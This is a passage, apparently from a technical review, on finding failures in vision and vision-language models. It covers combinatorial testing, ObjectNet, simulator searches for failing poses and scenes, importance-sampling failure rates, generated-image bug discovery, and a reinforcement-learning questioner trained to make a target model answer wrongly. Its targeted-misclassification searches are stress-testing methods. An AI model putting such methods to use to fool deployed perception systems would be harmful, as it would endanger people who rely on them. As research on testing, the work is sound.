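In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the low-order assumption holds for neural networks. They altered photographs from a car's camera, for example by changing the contrast or rotating the picture, and checked whether networks still predicted about the same steering angle. For each photograph, they dropped every change that moved the angle too far by itself, then combined the remaining changes in an array that covered every pair. For one photograph, 29 of the 121 tests still moved the angle too far in one network, and 95 did in another.

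Each change was harmless on its own, so these failures needed at least two changes. This is good evidence that testing one change at a time isn't enough. Testing pairs may not be enough either, because each test combined several changes and some of the failures may have needed three or more. The first step also discarded failures caused by a single change.

TestifAI, the system by Arif and colleagues, uses low-order tests to predict accuracy under three or four distortions. With three distortions at five strengths each, it runs the 90 tests that involve one or two distortions and predicts the results of the 125 that involve all three. Its statistical model also learns from the pairs how distortions interact, because multiplying the accuracies under single distortions would be enough only if the distortions acted independently.

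The small errors reported earlier suggest that interactions among three or four distortions usually have little effect on average accuracy. Testing the combinations with the fewest distortions also gave better predictions than testing the same number chosen at random from the whole space. But the estimates can be wrong when interactions among three distortions can't be predicted from pairs. Arif and colleagues recommend using some of the tests on triples if a tester suspects such interactions. Individual failures like those Wan and Wang found also aren't visible in averages.

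Nobody seems to have taken a large collection of natural failures of vision systems and found how many scene factors it takes to cause each one, as Kuhn and colleagues did for software. Until someone does, three is a reasonable strength to start with because the number of tests is manageable.

### Does covering more situations find more faults?

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say they aim to choose the right 100 kilometres instead of driving a million. This assumes that tests chosen for variety find more faults than the same amount of unplanned testing. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) complained that hardly anyone had measured whether this is true. Researchers had proposed ways to measure *situation coverage*, the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes, but had not rigorously checked whether higher coverage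 revealed more faults.

The researchers ran an experiment with a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the target to the nearest obstacle, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 kinds of situation. They then compared two testing methods. Both generated maps at random, but one ran every map, while the other ran only maps of a kind it hadn't tried yet. Each method had the same computing time to find seven faults that the researchers had planted in the car's software.

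| Average of five repetitions | Chosen for coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Kinds of situation covered | 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage more than doubled, but both methods found all the faults. Individually, the selected maps were slightly better at revealing faults, mostly two that occur only when the car overtakes. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the selected maps involved longer journeys, which also explains why the method ran fewer maps. In a further experiment, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found faults.

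The planted faults were too easy to find for a fair test. The typical random map revealed more than half of them, and about a third of runs ended in an accident even when the researchers had planted no fault. The earlier calculations show that random scenes quickly reveal a failure that occurs in one scene in five, and that an array helps most with rare combinations. The car also had no real vision system. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against covering arrays, but it is a good reason not to treat coverage as a measure of how many failures a team has found.

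### Fifty thousand photographs taken to order

Andrei Barbu and colleagues used a plan of this kind with real objects to build ObjectNet, published in 2019. In ordinary photographs, chairs stand upright in living rooms and hammers lie on workbenches, so a classifier can rely on the usual angle and setting. The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. One photograph might show a chair on its side in a bedroom, seen from above.

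Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The team checked each one and kept 50,000, discarding about 48%. The collection covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet's test photographs.

The team assigned the values at random rather than using a covering array, so it couldn't guarantee that every combination appeared. But because it chose the rotation, viewpoint and room independently, it could compare accuracy across the values of each factor. With photographs from the web, a drop in accuracy on overturned chairs might come from the unusual places where people photograph them.

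The result no longer describes the best systems. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP classified 72.3% of ObjectNet images correctly, while an older network with the same ImageNet score (76.2%) got 32.6%. A year later, Google's CoCa reached 82.7%. That figure is four years old, so current vision-language models probably do at least as well when they choose from the same list of labels. The improvement came mainly from training on far more varied images with captions, which agrees with the experiments in which networks handled new combinations better after seeing more varied ones.

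### What full coverage leaves out

A covering array can only combine the factors listed for it. ObjectNet's factors did not include the size of the object in the picture. In 2021, Ali Borji found that accuracy rose by about 20% to 30% when he cropped the photographs to the object, so some of the original drop in accuracy came from something other than rotation, viewpoint and room. A system can pass every test in an array for six-way combinations and still fail when an unlisted property changes.

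The values on the list are also coarse. "Dusk" includes everything from a bright evening sky to near darkness. Suppose a detector fails only in the darkest tenth of dusk, and only within a tenth of the angles that count as "from behind". A test marked "dusk, from behind" then has a 1% chance of showing the failure, even though that pair counts as covered. Dividing each factor into more values helps, but doubling the values requires at least four times as many tests for pairs and eight times as many for triples.

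Even when an image combines the right values, a detector can pass it by luck. The detector from the first section misses 30% of pedestrians who push a bicycle at night, so it has a 70% chance of passing one such image. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues likewise say of their checklist that one test per hazard can be instructive, but representative statistics need more. An array that covers all triples provides some repetition. Its 185 tests include each pair of values about seven times on average, with different values for the other factors. The detector has about an 8% chance of passing all seven.

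The share of tests that fail doesn't measure the system's error rate in use either, because an array has as many tests in snowstorms as on sunny afternoons, however common each is where the system will work.

Finally, a row in an array only describes a scene, and somebody has to make the image. ObjectNet's workers could turn a chair on its side, but nobody can ask them to put a child on an icy road at night. Testers need a computer to draw scenes like that.

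## How does search in a simulator find failing scenes?

A *renderer* is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. The description specifies the shapes, surfaces and positions of the objects, where the light comes from and where the camera is. Testers can use a renderer to show scenes that nobody could safely stage. They can also change one number in the description and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

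Yuille and Liu describe a small experiment of this kind, which tested a detector on pictures of a virtual sofa from several camera positions and gave it a score between 0 and 1 for each. From one side of the sofa, the detector scored 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal, but only 0.1 with the camera at 60 degrees.

Automated search repeats this kind of test in a loop:

1. A program picks values for the scene parameters, such as the camera's height and the colour of the sofa.
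2. The renderer draws the scene.
3. The target system gives its answer.
4. The program compares the answer with the scene description and computes a score for how badly the system failed.
5. A rule picks the next parameter values, usually based on the scores so far.

Nobody has to label the picture, because the program put the sofa in it. Testing is also fast. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) took about 15 seconds to render a realistic picture, but produced about 100 pictures a second by spreading the work over many machines. At that rate, all 9,765,625 scenes in the ten-factor example would take 27 hours instead of 81 working years. With thirteen factors, the scenes would take nearly five months, so the rule in step 5 still matters.

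### Ways to pick the next scene

The simplest rule is to pick every value at random and ignore the scores. This works well if failures are common. The results also show what share of the possible scenes fail, which a search that concentrates on bad scenes can't show directly.

A gradient-based search works out how the score would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction that makes the system do worse. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that calculus can trace the effect of each parameter on each pixel, the program can compute these slopes directly for a target system whose inner workings it can access. Otherwise it can estimate them by rendering two nearby scenes for each parameter:

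$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}.$$

Here $L$ is the score, $w_i$ is one parameter and $h$ is a small step. With nine parameters, one move takes 18 renders. The search can get stuck at a scene that is slightly worse than its neighbours but still not a failure. It also can't handle a choice such as "suitcase or no suitcase", which has no slope.

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenes. In each round it mixes the values of two scenes or changes single values, tests the system on the new scenes, and keeps the scenes on which the system did worst. It needs only the scores, so it works with yes-or-no scene settings and with systems that a tester can only query.

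### A school bus at every angle

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a simulator to test Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that the classifier recognised well from ordinary angles. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were things that might appear on a street, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the classifier was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs.

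Six numbers describe an object's pose, three for position and three for rotation. Alcorn and colleagues drew them at random and rendered each object against a plain background in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses. Lighting made little difference, but a tilt of 8 degrees or a shift of 2 pixels could be enough to make the classifier fail from a pose it had got right.

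The 97% was measured on random poses, so it is not the error rate in use, where most buses are upright. It may also overstate the share of failure cases, because the random poses include distant objects and odd angles, and the classifier's correct answers were mostly for objects near the camera. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified objects, so there may be some that people can't recognise. They also consider naming an object in an arbitrary pose to be an ill-posed task.

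Random search finds failures immediately when 97% of poses fail. Alcorn and colleagues therefore compared search methods on the harder task of making the classifier give one particular wrong label. They used the 50 most frequent wrong labels for each object as targets.

| Search method | Runs that produced the chosen label | Typical confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at promising distances | 78% | 0.29 |
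| Estimated slopes | 92% | 0.41 |
| Slopes from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Each run had 100 steps, but a step with estimated slopes takes 18 renders and a random step takes one, so random search might have caught up if it had used as many renders. The differentiable renderer produced poorer images and noisy slopes, and Alcorn and colleagues warn that its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

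### Do other systems fail on the same poses?

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues then took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested other systems on them. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. Both classifiers were trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3.

These figures are weaker evidence that the failures transfer than they look, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects. It would have failed on nearly all the chosen poses even if its weaknesses had nothing to do with Inception-v3's. The wrong labels are better evidence. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%, both far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels.

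YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, could be tested on 13 of the objects. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of poses that Inception-v3 had got right with high confidence. Its recognition rate on the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 varied widely by object, with 0.3% for the school bus and 67% for the umbrella.

Training AlexNet on failing poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven other objects of the same kinds was still 89.2%. AlexNet had learned to recognise particular 3D models from all sides, and little of that carried over to other 3D models of the same kinds of object.

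### Unusual poses since 2018

Networks have improved since then, partly because they train on far more images. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* points out that it would be hard to collect enough photographs of oddly posed objects to match such training sets, one of which has 300 million images. It also found that automatically altering ordinary training photographs was not an easy solution.

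People also find some poses harder than others. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people got 98.9% right with unlimited viewing time, 88.4% after seeing the picture for 150 milliseconds, and 69.8% after 40 milliseconds. Even at 40 milliseconds, they made different errors from the networks. People relied more on an object's structure and less on its details than the networks did. Most of the vision-language models tested also had trouble with these poses, but Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well. There seem to be no comparable published results for the leading models of 2026.

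*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) measured how unstable nine networks' internal descriptions of an object are as the viewpoint changes. The networks included CLIP and DINOv2, which many larger systems use to process images. The paper separates two kinds of unstable view. In the first, the object is still recognisable, such as a cushion seen from a rare angle, so an error is a failure case. In the second, people may not be able to tell what the object is either, such as a painting seen from the side, where only its edge is visible. An automated search will find both kinds, so a person still has to check the results.

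### Surfaces that confuse a pair of cameras

A simulator can also vary a known hazard by degrees. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016), in *UnrealStereo*, did this for systems that judge distance from two cameras, the same kind of system for which Zendel's team had listed hazards. Such a system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $d$ is the shift, the point is at distance

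$$z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

With $f = 1{,}000$ pixels, cameras half a metre apart and a shift of 10 pixels, the point is 50 metres away. A 3-pixel error in the shift would change the estimate to 38 or 71 metres.

Some surfaces make the matching difficult. A blank wall has no features to match, a shiny screen looks different from each camera, and a glass door shows both the glass and the room behind it. Zhang and colleagues built virtual rooms with these surfaces and, step by step, made the screen shinier, the walls plainer and the door more transparent. The simulator supplied the exact distances, even for the surfaces that disrupt laser scanners. The table gives the percentage of pixels with an error above 3 pixels. KITTI is a collection of real street scenes.

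| Algorithm | KITTI overall | Very shiny | Fairly blank | Very blank | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-CNN | 4.5 | 59.6 | 39.7 | 89.5 | 46.4 |
| CoR | 4.9 | 27.6 | 20.0 | 79.9 | 30.9 |
| SPS-St | 5.1 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 79.8 | 31.6 |
| ELAS | 9.3 | 64.5 | 47.6 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| DispNetC | 10.7 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 86.5 |

MC-CNN had the best overall score on the real scenes, but it made about twice as many errors as CoR on very shiny surfaces, so a buyer who needs accuracy on shiny cars would choose wrongly by relying on the overall score. DispNetC did equally badly on fairly blank and very blank walls, while the others got much worse as the walls became blanker. A test at only one level of blankness would miss this difference.

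### What is in the mug?

Leclerc and colleagues built 3DB as a general tool for such tests. The user supplies 3D objects and backgrounds, chooses what may vary, and gets a summary of where the system fails. They tried it on ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier.

One experiment placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The classifier recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, although mugs are usually indoors. The likely reason is clutter, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Some failures occurred only when two factors combined. For example, the classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but not when the enlarged orange was set against one sunlit mountain landscape.

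The classifier also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. The team noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. To test this, they filled the virtual mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle" became more common as the team added water or milk. One person did all of this in less than a day.

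### A camera inside a car

Carmakers want cameras that can detect when a driver is holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested two BMW prototypes and three general vision-language models on rendered images of a car's interior.

They varied the driver's sex, build, expression, clothing, seat belt and phone, along with the lighting, a child seat, a suitcase and some small objects. The listed values allow about 8.7 million combinations, not counting the suitcase's angle. Some are impossible, such as a suitcase and a child on the same seat, and the tool removes them.

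Each system answered a fixed set of questions, such as which way the child seat faces. The scene description contains the right answers, so a program can compute the *fitness*, the number that guides the search:

$$F = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer } i \text{ is right}\}.$$

The seat belt, the phones, the suitcase and the child seat have weights of 0.10 per question. The driver's sex and expression, a cola bottle and a cola can have weights of 0.05. The twelve weights add up to 1, so a system that gets only the child seat's direction and the driver's expression wrong scores 0.85. (The paper also divides by the number of features, but its thresholds only make sense without that.)

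An evolutionary search looked for scenes with low fitness. A second score rewarded scenes that differed from earlier ones, so that the search wouldn't return the same failure with the suitcase turned slightly. Each run tested about 480 to 610 scenes, except runs on the small model Moondream 2, which tested 200 to 290. The numbers vary presumably because each run had a fixed time limit. The table shows the percentage of tested scenes that failed, first counting any wrong answer, then counting only scenes with a fitness of about 0.8 or less.

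| System | Any error, search | Any error, random | Serious, search | Serious, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.2 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 38.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| BMW prototype | 66.5 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| Moondream 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sorokin and Friedl report that search finds up to ten times as many failures as random testing. The tenfold figure is for serious failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When any error counts, search found only 1.6 times as many for that model. Random testing already finds errors in more than a third of scenes, which leaves less room for improvement.

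The search found more failures but hardly any new kinds of failure. When Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing pictures by similarity, both methods reached all the groups for the three general models, and almost equal shares for BMW's prototypes. The most frequent error for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the prototypes was the direction of the child seat. GPT-5 Chat most often called a happy driver serious. (Both general models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.)

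The systems also sometimes gave different answers to the same picture, though Sorokin and Friedl report over 90% consistency when they repeated inputs. A search that keeps the worst results will keep some that were bad only by chance, so a team should run each failing scene several times before reporting it.

In a second experiment, the systems described the scene freely, and the program compared the description with a reference caption made from the scene values. This is a much weaker check. One description counted as a failure partly because it supposedly left out the seat belt, although it says that the driver is buckled in.

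### Turning rare scenes into a failure rate

None of these percentages is the rate at which a system fails in use, because the search went looking for trouble. In a simulator, a tester can correct for this by weighting each failure by $p(s)/q(s)$, the scene's frequency in use divided by its frequency in testing, because she sets $q$ herself. This method is called importance sampling. For $n$ test scenes, the estimated failure rate is

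$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the system fails on scene $s_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a child steps out from behind a parked car in one of every 10,000 scenes. A tester makes half of her 2,000 scenes like this. The system fails on 100 of the 1,000 scenes with a child and on none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5%, but each failure has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is

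$$\hat r = \frac{100 \times 0.0002}{2{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

or one failure in 100,000 scenes. Finding 100 such failures by ordinary random sampling would take about 10 million scenes.

The estimated failure rate for scenes with a child is accurate to within about a fifth. But by the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary scenes without a failure show only that the system fails on fewer than 0.3% of them, and 0.3% is 300 times the estimated overall failure rate. The tester therefore needs a much larger test of ordinary scenes. She also needs to know how often children step out, because if they do so three times as often as she assumed, the true overall rate is three times her estimate.

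The evolutionary search in the in-car study can't be corrected in this way, because nobody knows how likely it was to generate each scene. In *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues described a driving test method that makes other cars behave dangerously at critical moments and then reweights the results. They reported that it reduced the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They mainly tested driving decisions, but a vision system's errors also depend on how things look.

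### Does the failure come from the renderer?

A system may fail on a rendered face because the skin looks like plastic. Yuille and Liu accept simulated tests only if the rendered images represent real ones accurately enough. Several teams have measured that accuracy by comparing rendered images with photographs.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | Classifier's first label on 56 photographs and matching renders | 71% |
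| Leclerc and colleagues | Right or wrong on scenes recreated in a real room | 85% |
| Sorokin and Friedl | Twelve features in each of 53 scenes recreated in a real car | 89% |

The 85% is the most convincing figure. For each object, Leclerc and colleagues chose five renders that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They arranged the real object in a matching room, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view. Since half the renders were failures, guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

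The 89% agreement in the car looks better but is a less useful measure of failures, because it counts every feature, including the many that the system got right in both pictures. If a system got 5% of features wrong only in the renders and another 5% wrong only in the photographs, agreement would be 90% even though no failure had carried over. The system's results differed most between renders and photographs for suitcases behind the front seats and black belts over black shirts. Its results for drivers' expressions were consistent, but this system was BMW's lighter prototype, and nobody checked whether GPT-5 Chat also mistakes real happy drivers for serious ones.

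Zhang and colleagues marked shiny and blank surfaces in real photographs and compared the five algorithms' errors on those surfaces with their errors in the simulator. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.87. With only five algorithms, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The lowest correlation, for blank surfaces in the KITTI dataset, rose to 0.54 when the team used fairly blank virtual walls instead of very blank ones, so part of the mismatch came from making the virtual walls too blank.

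As systems improve, false failures caused by the renderer, like validators' mistakes, make up a larger share of the reported failures. If a system really fails on 1% of scenes and the renderer causes false failures on another 1%, half of the reported failures are false. Leclerc and colleagues measured their 85% agreement on a classifier that gets 30% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong, and agreement might be lower for a much better classifier.

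Rendered scenes can also fail to reproduce errors that a classifier makes on real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues rendered scenes to match photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Where the photograph looked ordinary, the classifier got about 45% of the renders right, so a search in their simulator would have missed those failures.

### The cost of the virtual objects

Rendering takes little effort, but somebody has to make or buy the objects in the scene. Zhang and colleagues bought detailed virtual houses and streets for less than 50 dollars each, and some were free. They recorded each object's material once, and the program could then mark every shiny or transparent area automatically. Single objects took more effort. Alcorn and colleagues rejected about 70 of the 100 models they bought. Leclerc and colleagues scanned real objects in 3D, then adjusted the surfaces by hand because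 scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light. Recreating the 53 car scenes for the comparison took up to six hours, or about seven minutes each.

As a result, these tests use few objects. Leclerc and colleagues covered 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and Alcorn and colleagues used one school bus to represent all school buses. One object can represent its class poorly. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl against a plain white background only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. The cause was probably that particular bowl rather than the renderer, because the bowl was among the objects on which renders and real photographs agreed best.

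### Simulators learned from video

Several companies now train networks on recorded video to generate new scenes, which avoids the need to build virtual objects. In March 2025 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, presented GAIA-2, which generates driving video. Wayve says users can set the weather, the road layout and what other vehicles do, including dangerous manoeuvres. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo says the simulator generates both camera and laser-scanner data and can create scenes in which a virtual car encounters a tornado or an elephant.

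These are the developers' own accounts, and there is little outside evidence. Sorokin and Friedl considered using generative tools, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, to make their renders look more real. In preliminary experiments, such tools moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side, so the scene description no longer gave the right answers. If the driver is holding a phone in the description but has empty hands in the new picture, the program will count a correct answer as a failure. An older technique that changes only colours and textures worked better, raising agreement with the real car by 2.6%.

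A learned simulator is also hardest to trust on rare scenes, because its training recordings contain few of them. Waymo can compare a generated rush hour with thousands of real ones, but it has hardly any footage of elephants on the road. An independent team could recreate some generated scenes on a test track, with a dummy in place of the child, and count how many of the failures recur, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

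## Can generative models and AI questioners take over the search?

A text-to-image model generates an image from a sentence, so a tester who wants a picture of a crayfish in a net doesn't need a 3D model of either. A vision-language model can write questions about the picture and mark the answers. Together, these models can do nearly all the work that earlier methods gave to people. Searching then takes little human effort, and the hard part is deciding which reported failures are real.

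### Fifteen million generated pictures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined Imagen, which draws pictures from text, with Flamingo, which describes pictures in text. Their main target was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. The search has five steps:

1. Imagen draws many pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". Nobody has to label them, because the prompt names the object.
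2. The classifier labels each picture, and the program keeps the bad mistakes, where the right label isn't even among the classifier's top three.
3. The program sorts these failures by the wrong label and groups the ones that look alike.
4. Flamingo describes each group in a few short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower".
5. Imagen draws fresh pictures from the longer description. If the classifier fails on these more often than on the plain ones, the description names a failure mode. The program then drops sentences and adjectives to find a shorter description that works as well.

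Many explanations can fit the same group of failures, so in the fifth step the program tests each one on new pictures. Deblinder's reports and the image groups of *Domino* lacked such a test.

| Object and wrong label | Words added to the prompt | Wrong label, plain prompt | Wrong label, longer prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | the background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14 |
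| Fly, "bee" | it is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 |
| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | it is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721 |

Wiles and colleagues picked the three objects at random and the wrong labels by hand. For each prompt, they generated pictures until 20 had received the wrong label. That took 9.1 million pictures for the plain Persian cat and about 1,200 for the crayfish in a net. With only 20 errors per prompt, the ratio between two prompts' error rates could be off by a factor of nearly two, but the net clearly has a large effect.

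The search didn't find the worst description, though. A person trying to make the classifier mistake a cat for a snow leopard would probably think of snow. When the prompt described the Persian cat walking in the snow, the classifier labeled it "snow leopard" five times as often as with the green background, and its rate of bad mistakes of all kinds rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. Imagen mostly generates common scenes, so a search that starts from plain prompts rarely produces a cat in the snow.

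Imagen's pictures are also easier to classify than real photographs. The classifier misclassified 8% to 18% of ImageNet's test photographs of the three objects, but only 0.11% to 0.93% of the plain generated images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen produces more typical examples than photographers do.

### Do real photographs cause the same errors?

The classifier made the same mistakes on pictures from two other generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The more important check used photographs from Google Image Search. The classifier labeled none of 30 photographs of flies as a bee, but it mislabeled two of 30 photographs of flies on flowers that way. For crayfish, the "chainlink fence" errors rose from zero to four.

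These numbers are too small to prove much. By chance alone, both bee errors would fall in the flower group one time in four, and all four fence errors would fall in the net group about one time in 18.

A larger check tested five versions of ResNet-50 on 36 other pairs of an object and a wrong label, using the first 100 search results for each prompt. The expected error appeared for only six pairs. In one of them, the share of robins that the networks labeled as hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the search was for flying robins.

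Wiles and colleagues think there were too few photographs, which plausibly explains the errors that affect one generated picture in 100, but not all of them. The classifier mistook a white envelope with a red dot for a ping-pong ball in 75% of generated pictures, yet this pair isn't among the six. Either the search engine didn't return such envelopes, or Imagen's envelopes looked different from real ones.

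Some of the failures may also be Imagen's mistakes rather than the classifier's. Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, even from unambiguous prompts. The rate must have been lower for the three objects in the table, since the classifier failed on fewer pictures than that, but in an unknown share of its rare "errors" the classifier could have correctly labeled a picture of the wrong object. Complicated prompts are riskier. When the prompt described a salt shaker with a lemon slice on its side, Imagen drew a lemon and no visible salt shaker. A tester can catch such cases by checking the 20 failing pictures.

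### Editing a caption

*LANCE* (2023) stays closer to real images by editing photographs that have a known label and a caption. A language model changes a detail of the caption, for example from "a dog on a beach" to "a dog on a snowy road", and an image generator edits the photograph to match. If the classifier's prediction then changes, the edit is the likely cause, provided it didn't alter the dog.

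A language model can also generalise from failures that a program has already found. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built MultiMon, which searches a large text collection for pairs of captions that differ in meaning but that CLIP's text encoder turns into nearly the same numbers. GPT-4 then describes what the pairs have in common.

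This produced 14 descriptions, each covering hundreds of captions. According to one, the encoder ignores quantifiers, so it represents "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" alike. Many other systems use CLIP, and the same captions caused errors in image generators, including Midjourney 5.1 and DALL-E.

This can mislead anyone who tests with generated images. If a tester asks such a generator for a few books and then for many, it may produce nearly the same image both times. If she trusts the captions, she will attribute the generator's mistake to the target system.

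### A questioner that learns from wrong answers

Testing a vision-language model requires choosing a question as well as a picture. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write questions that another gets wrong. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

Their method uses three models. The *questioner* generates two questions about a photograph, and the *answerer*, the target system, answers them. The *verifier*, a larger model, checks whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right. Only the questioner changes during training. A valid question must be grammatical, ask one thing, require the image and have one clear answer. These criteria are close to those Sheng and colleagues gave their human validators.

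The reward for a question is

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{opening}})\,V\,(1 - C) - \lambda_2\,(1 - V).$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, $C$ is 1 if the target answered correctly and 0 if not, and the two $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The questioner gets a positive reward only for a valid question that the target gets wrong, and is penalized for an invalid one.

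The two $\delta$ terms pay for variety. The first compares the new question with earlier ones that the target got wrong on the same photograph. It uses lists of numbers that represent their meaning:

$$\delta_{\text{meaning}} = 1 - \max_{q'} \cos(q, q').$$

A close paraphrase of an earlier success scores nearly zero. The second term is

$$\delta_{\text{opening}} = \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ is how many questions in a record for the whole photo collection start with the same two words. After 99 questions that start with "How many", the next one scores 0.01.

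For each photograph, the program samples several sets of questions and compares each set's reward with the group's average. It then makes the better sets more likely and the worse ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the questioner close to its original behaviour.

Jain and colleagues used 1,000 COCO photographs. In the main test, the questioner and the target were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. A model that had played no part in the training, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the results. Five other ways of producing questions served as comparisons or variants:

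- the untrained questioner
- a questioner trained on existing collections of hard questions (fine-tuning)
- ConMe, an earlier method that writes new questions after seeing the target's first answers
- expert iteration, which retrains the questioner five times on its own successes
- fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

| Method | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of meaning | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
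|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 56.3 | 0.30 | 109 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.9% | 37.0% | 43.8 | 0.23 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 53.4 | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 61.8 | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 65.0 | 0.53 | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 85.4 | 0.57 | 109 |

Reinforcement learning clearly raised the failure rate and the variety of questions, which went from covering 109 skills to 126. The skills in the last column are kinds of task, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object, which a language model and a clustering program identified from the questions. Adding fine-tuning raised the failure rate further but brought the number of skills back to 109. The paper's conclusion describes 126 against 109 as a difference in the number of failures, but both are counts of skills.

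The failure rate alone doesn't show how much the variety terms matter. When the team removed both, the target got 66.7% of questions wrong, the highest rate in the study, but the variety of openings fell from 0.53 to 0.16 because the questioner kept reusing a few templates such as "How many". A machine rewarded for every failure repeats what works, as the workers in the study by Li and colleagues did, but it does so much faster.

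Stronger targets gave fewer wrong answers. The share fell from 47.6% for the 3-billion-parameter target to 44.6% for a larger version and 29.4% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. With a larger questioner, the share for Qwen3-VL-8B rose to 39.0%, so a low failure rate may only mean that the questioner was too weak for the target. All three targets had difficulty reading signs, logos and labels, but Qwen3-VL-8B was much better than the others at spotting small differences.

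As training went on, the questions grew longer and more contrived. One was which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. Such a question can reveal a real weakness in spatial reasoning, but few users would ask it, and a person judging the answer may struggle too.

### Starting from a known answer

When an AI questioner invents a question, someone has to work out the answer. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) avoids this by altering images and texts for which people have already supplied the answer.

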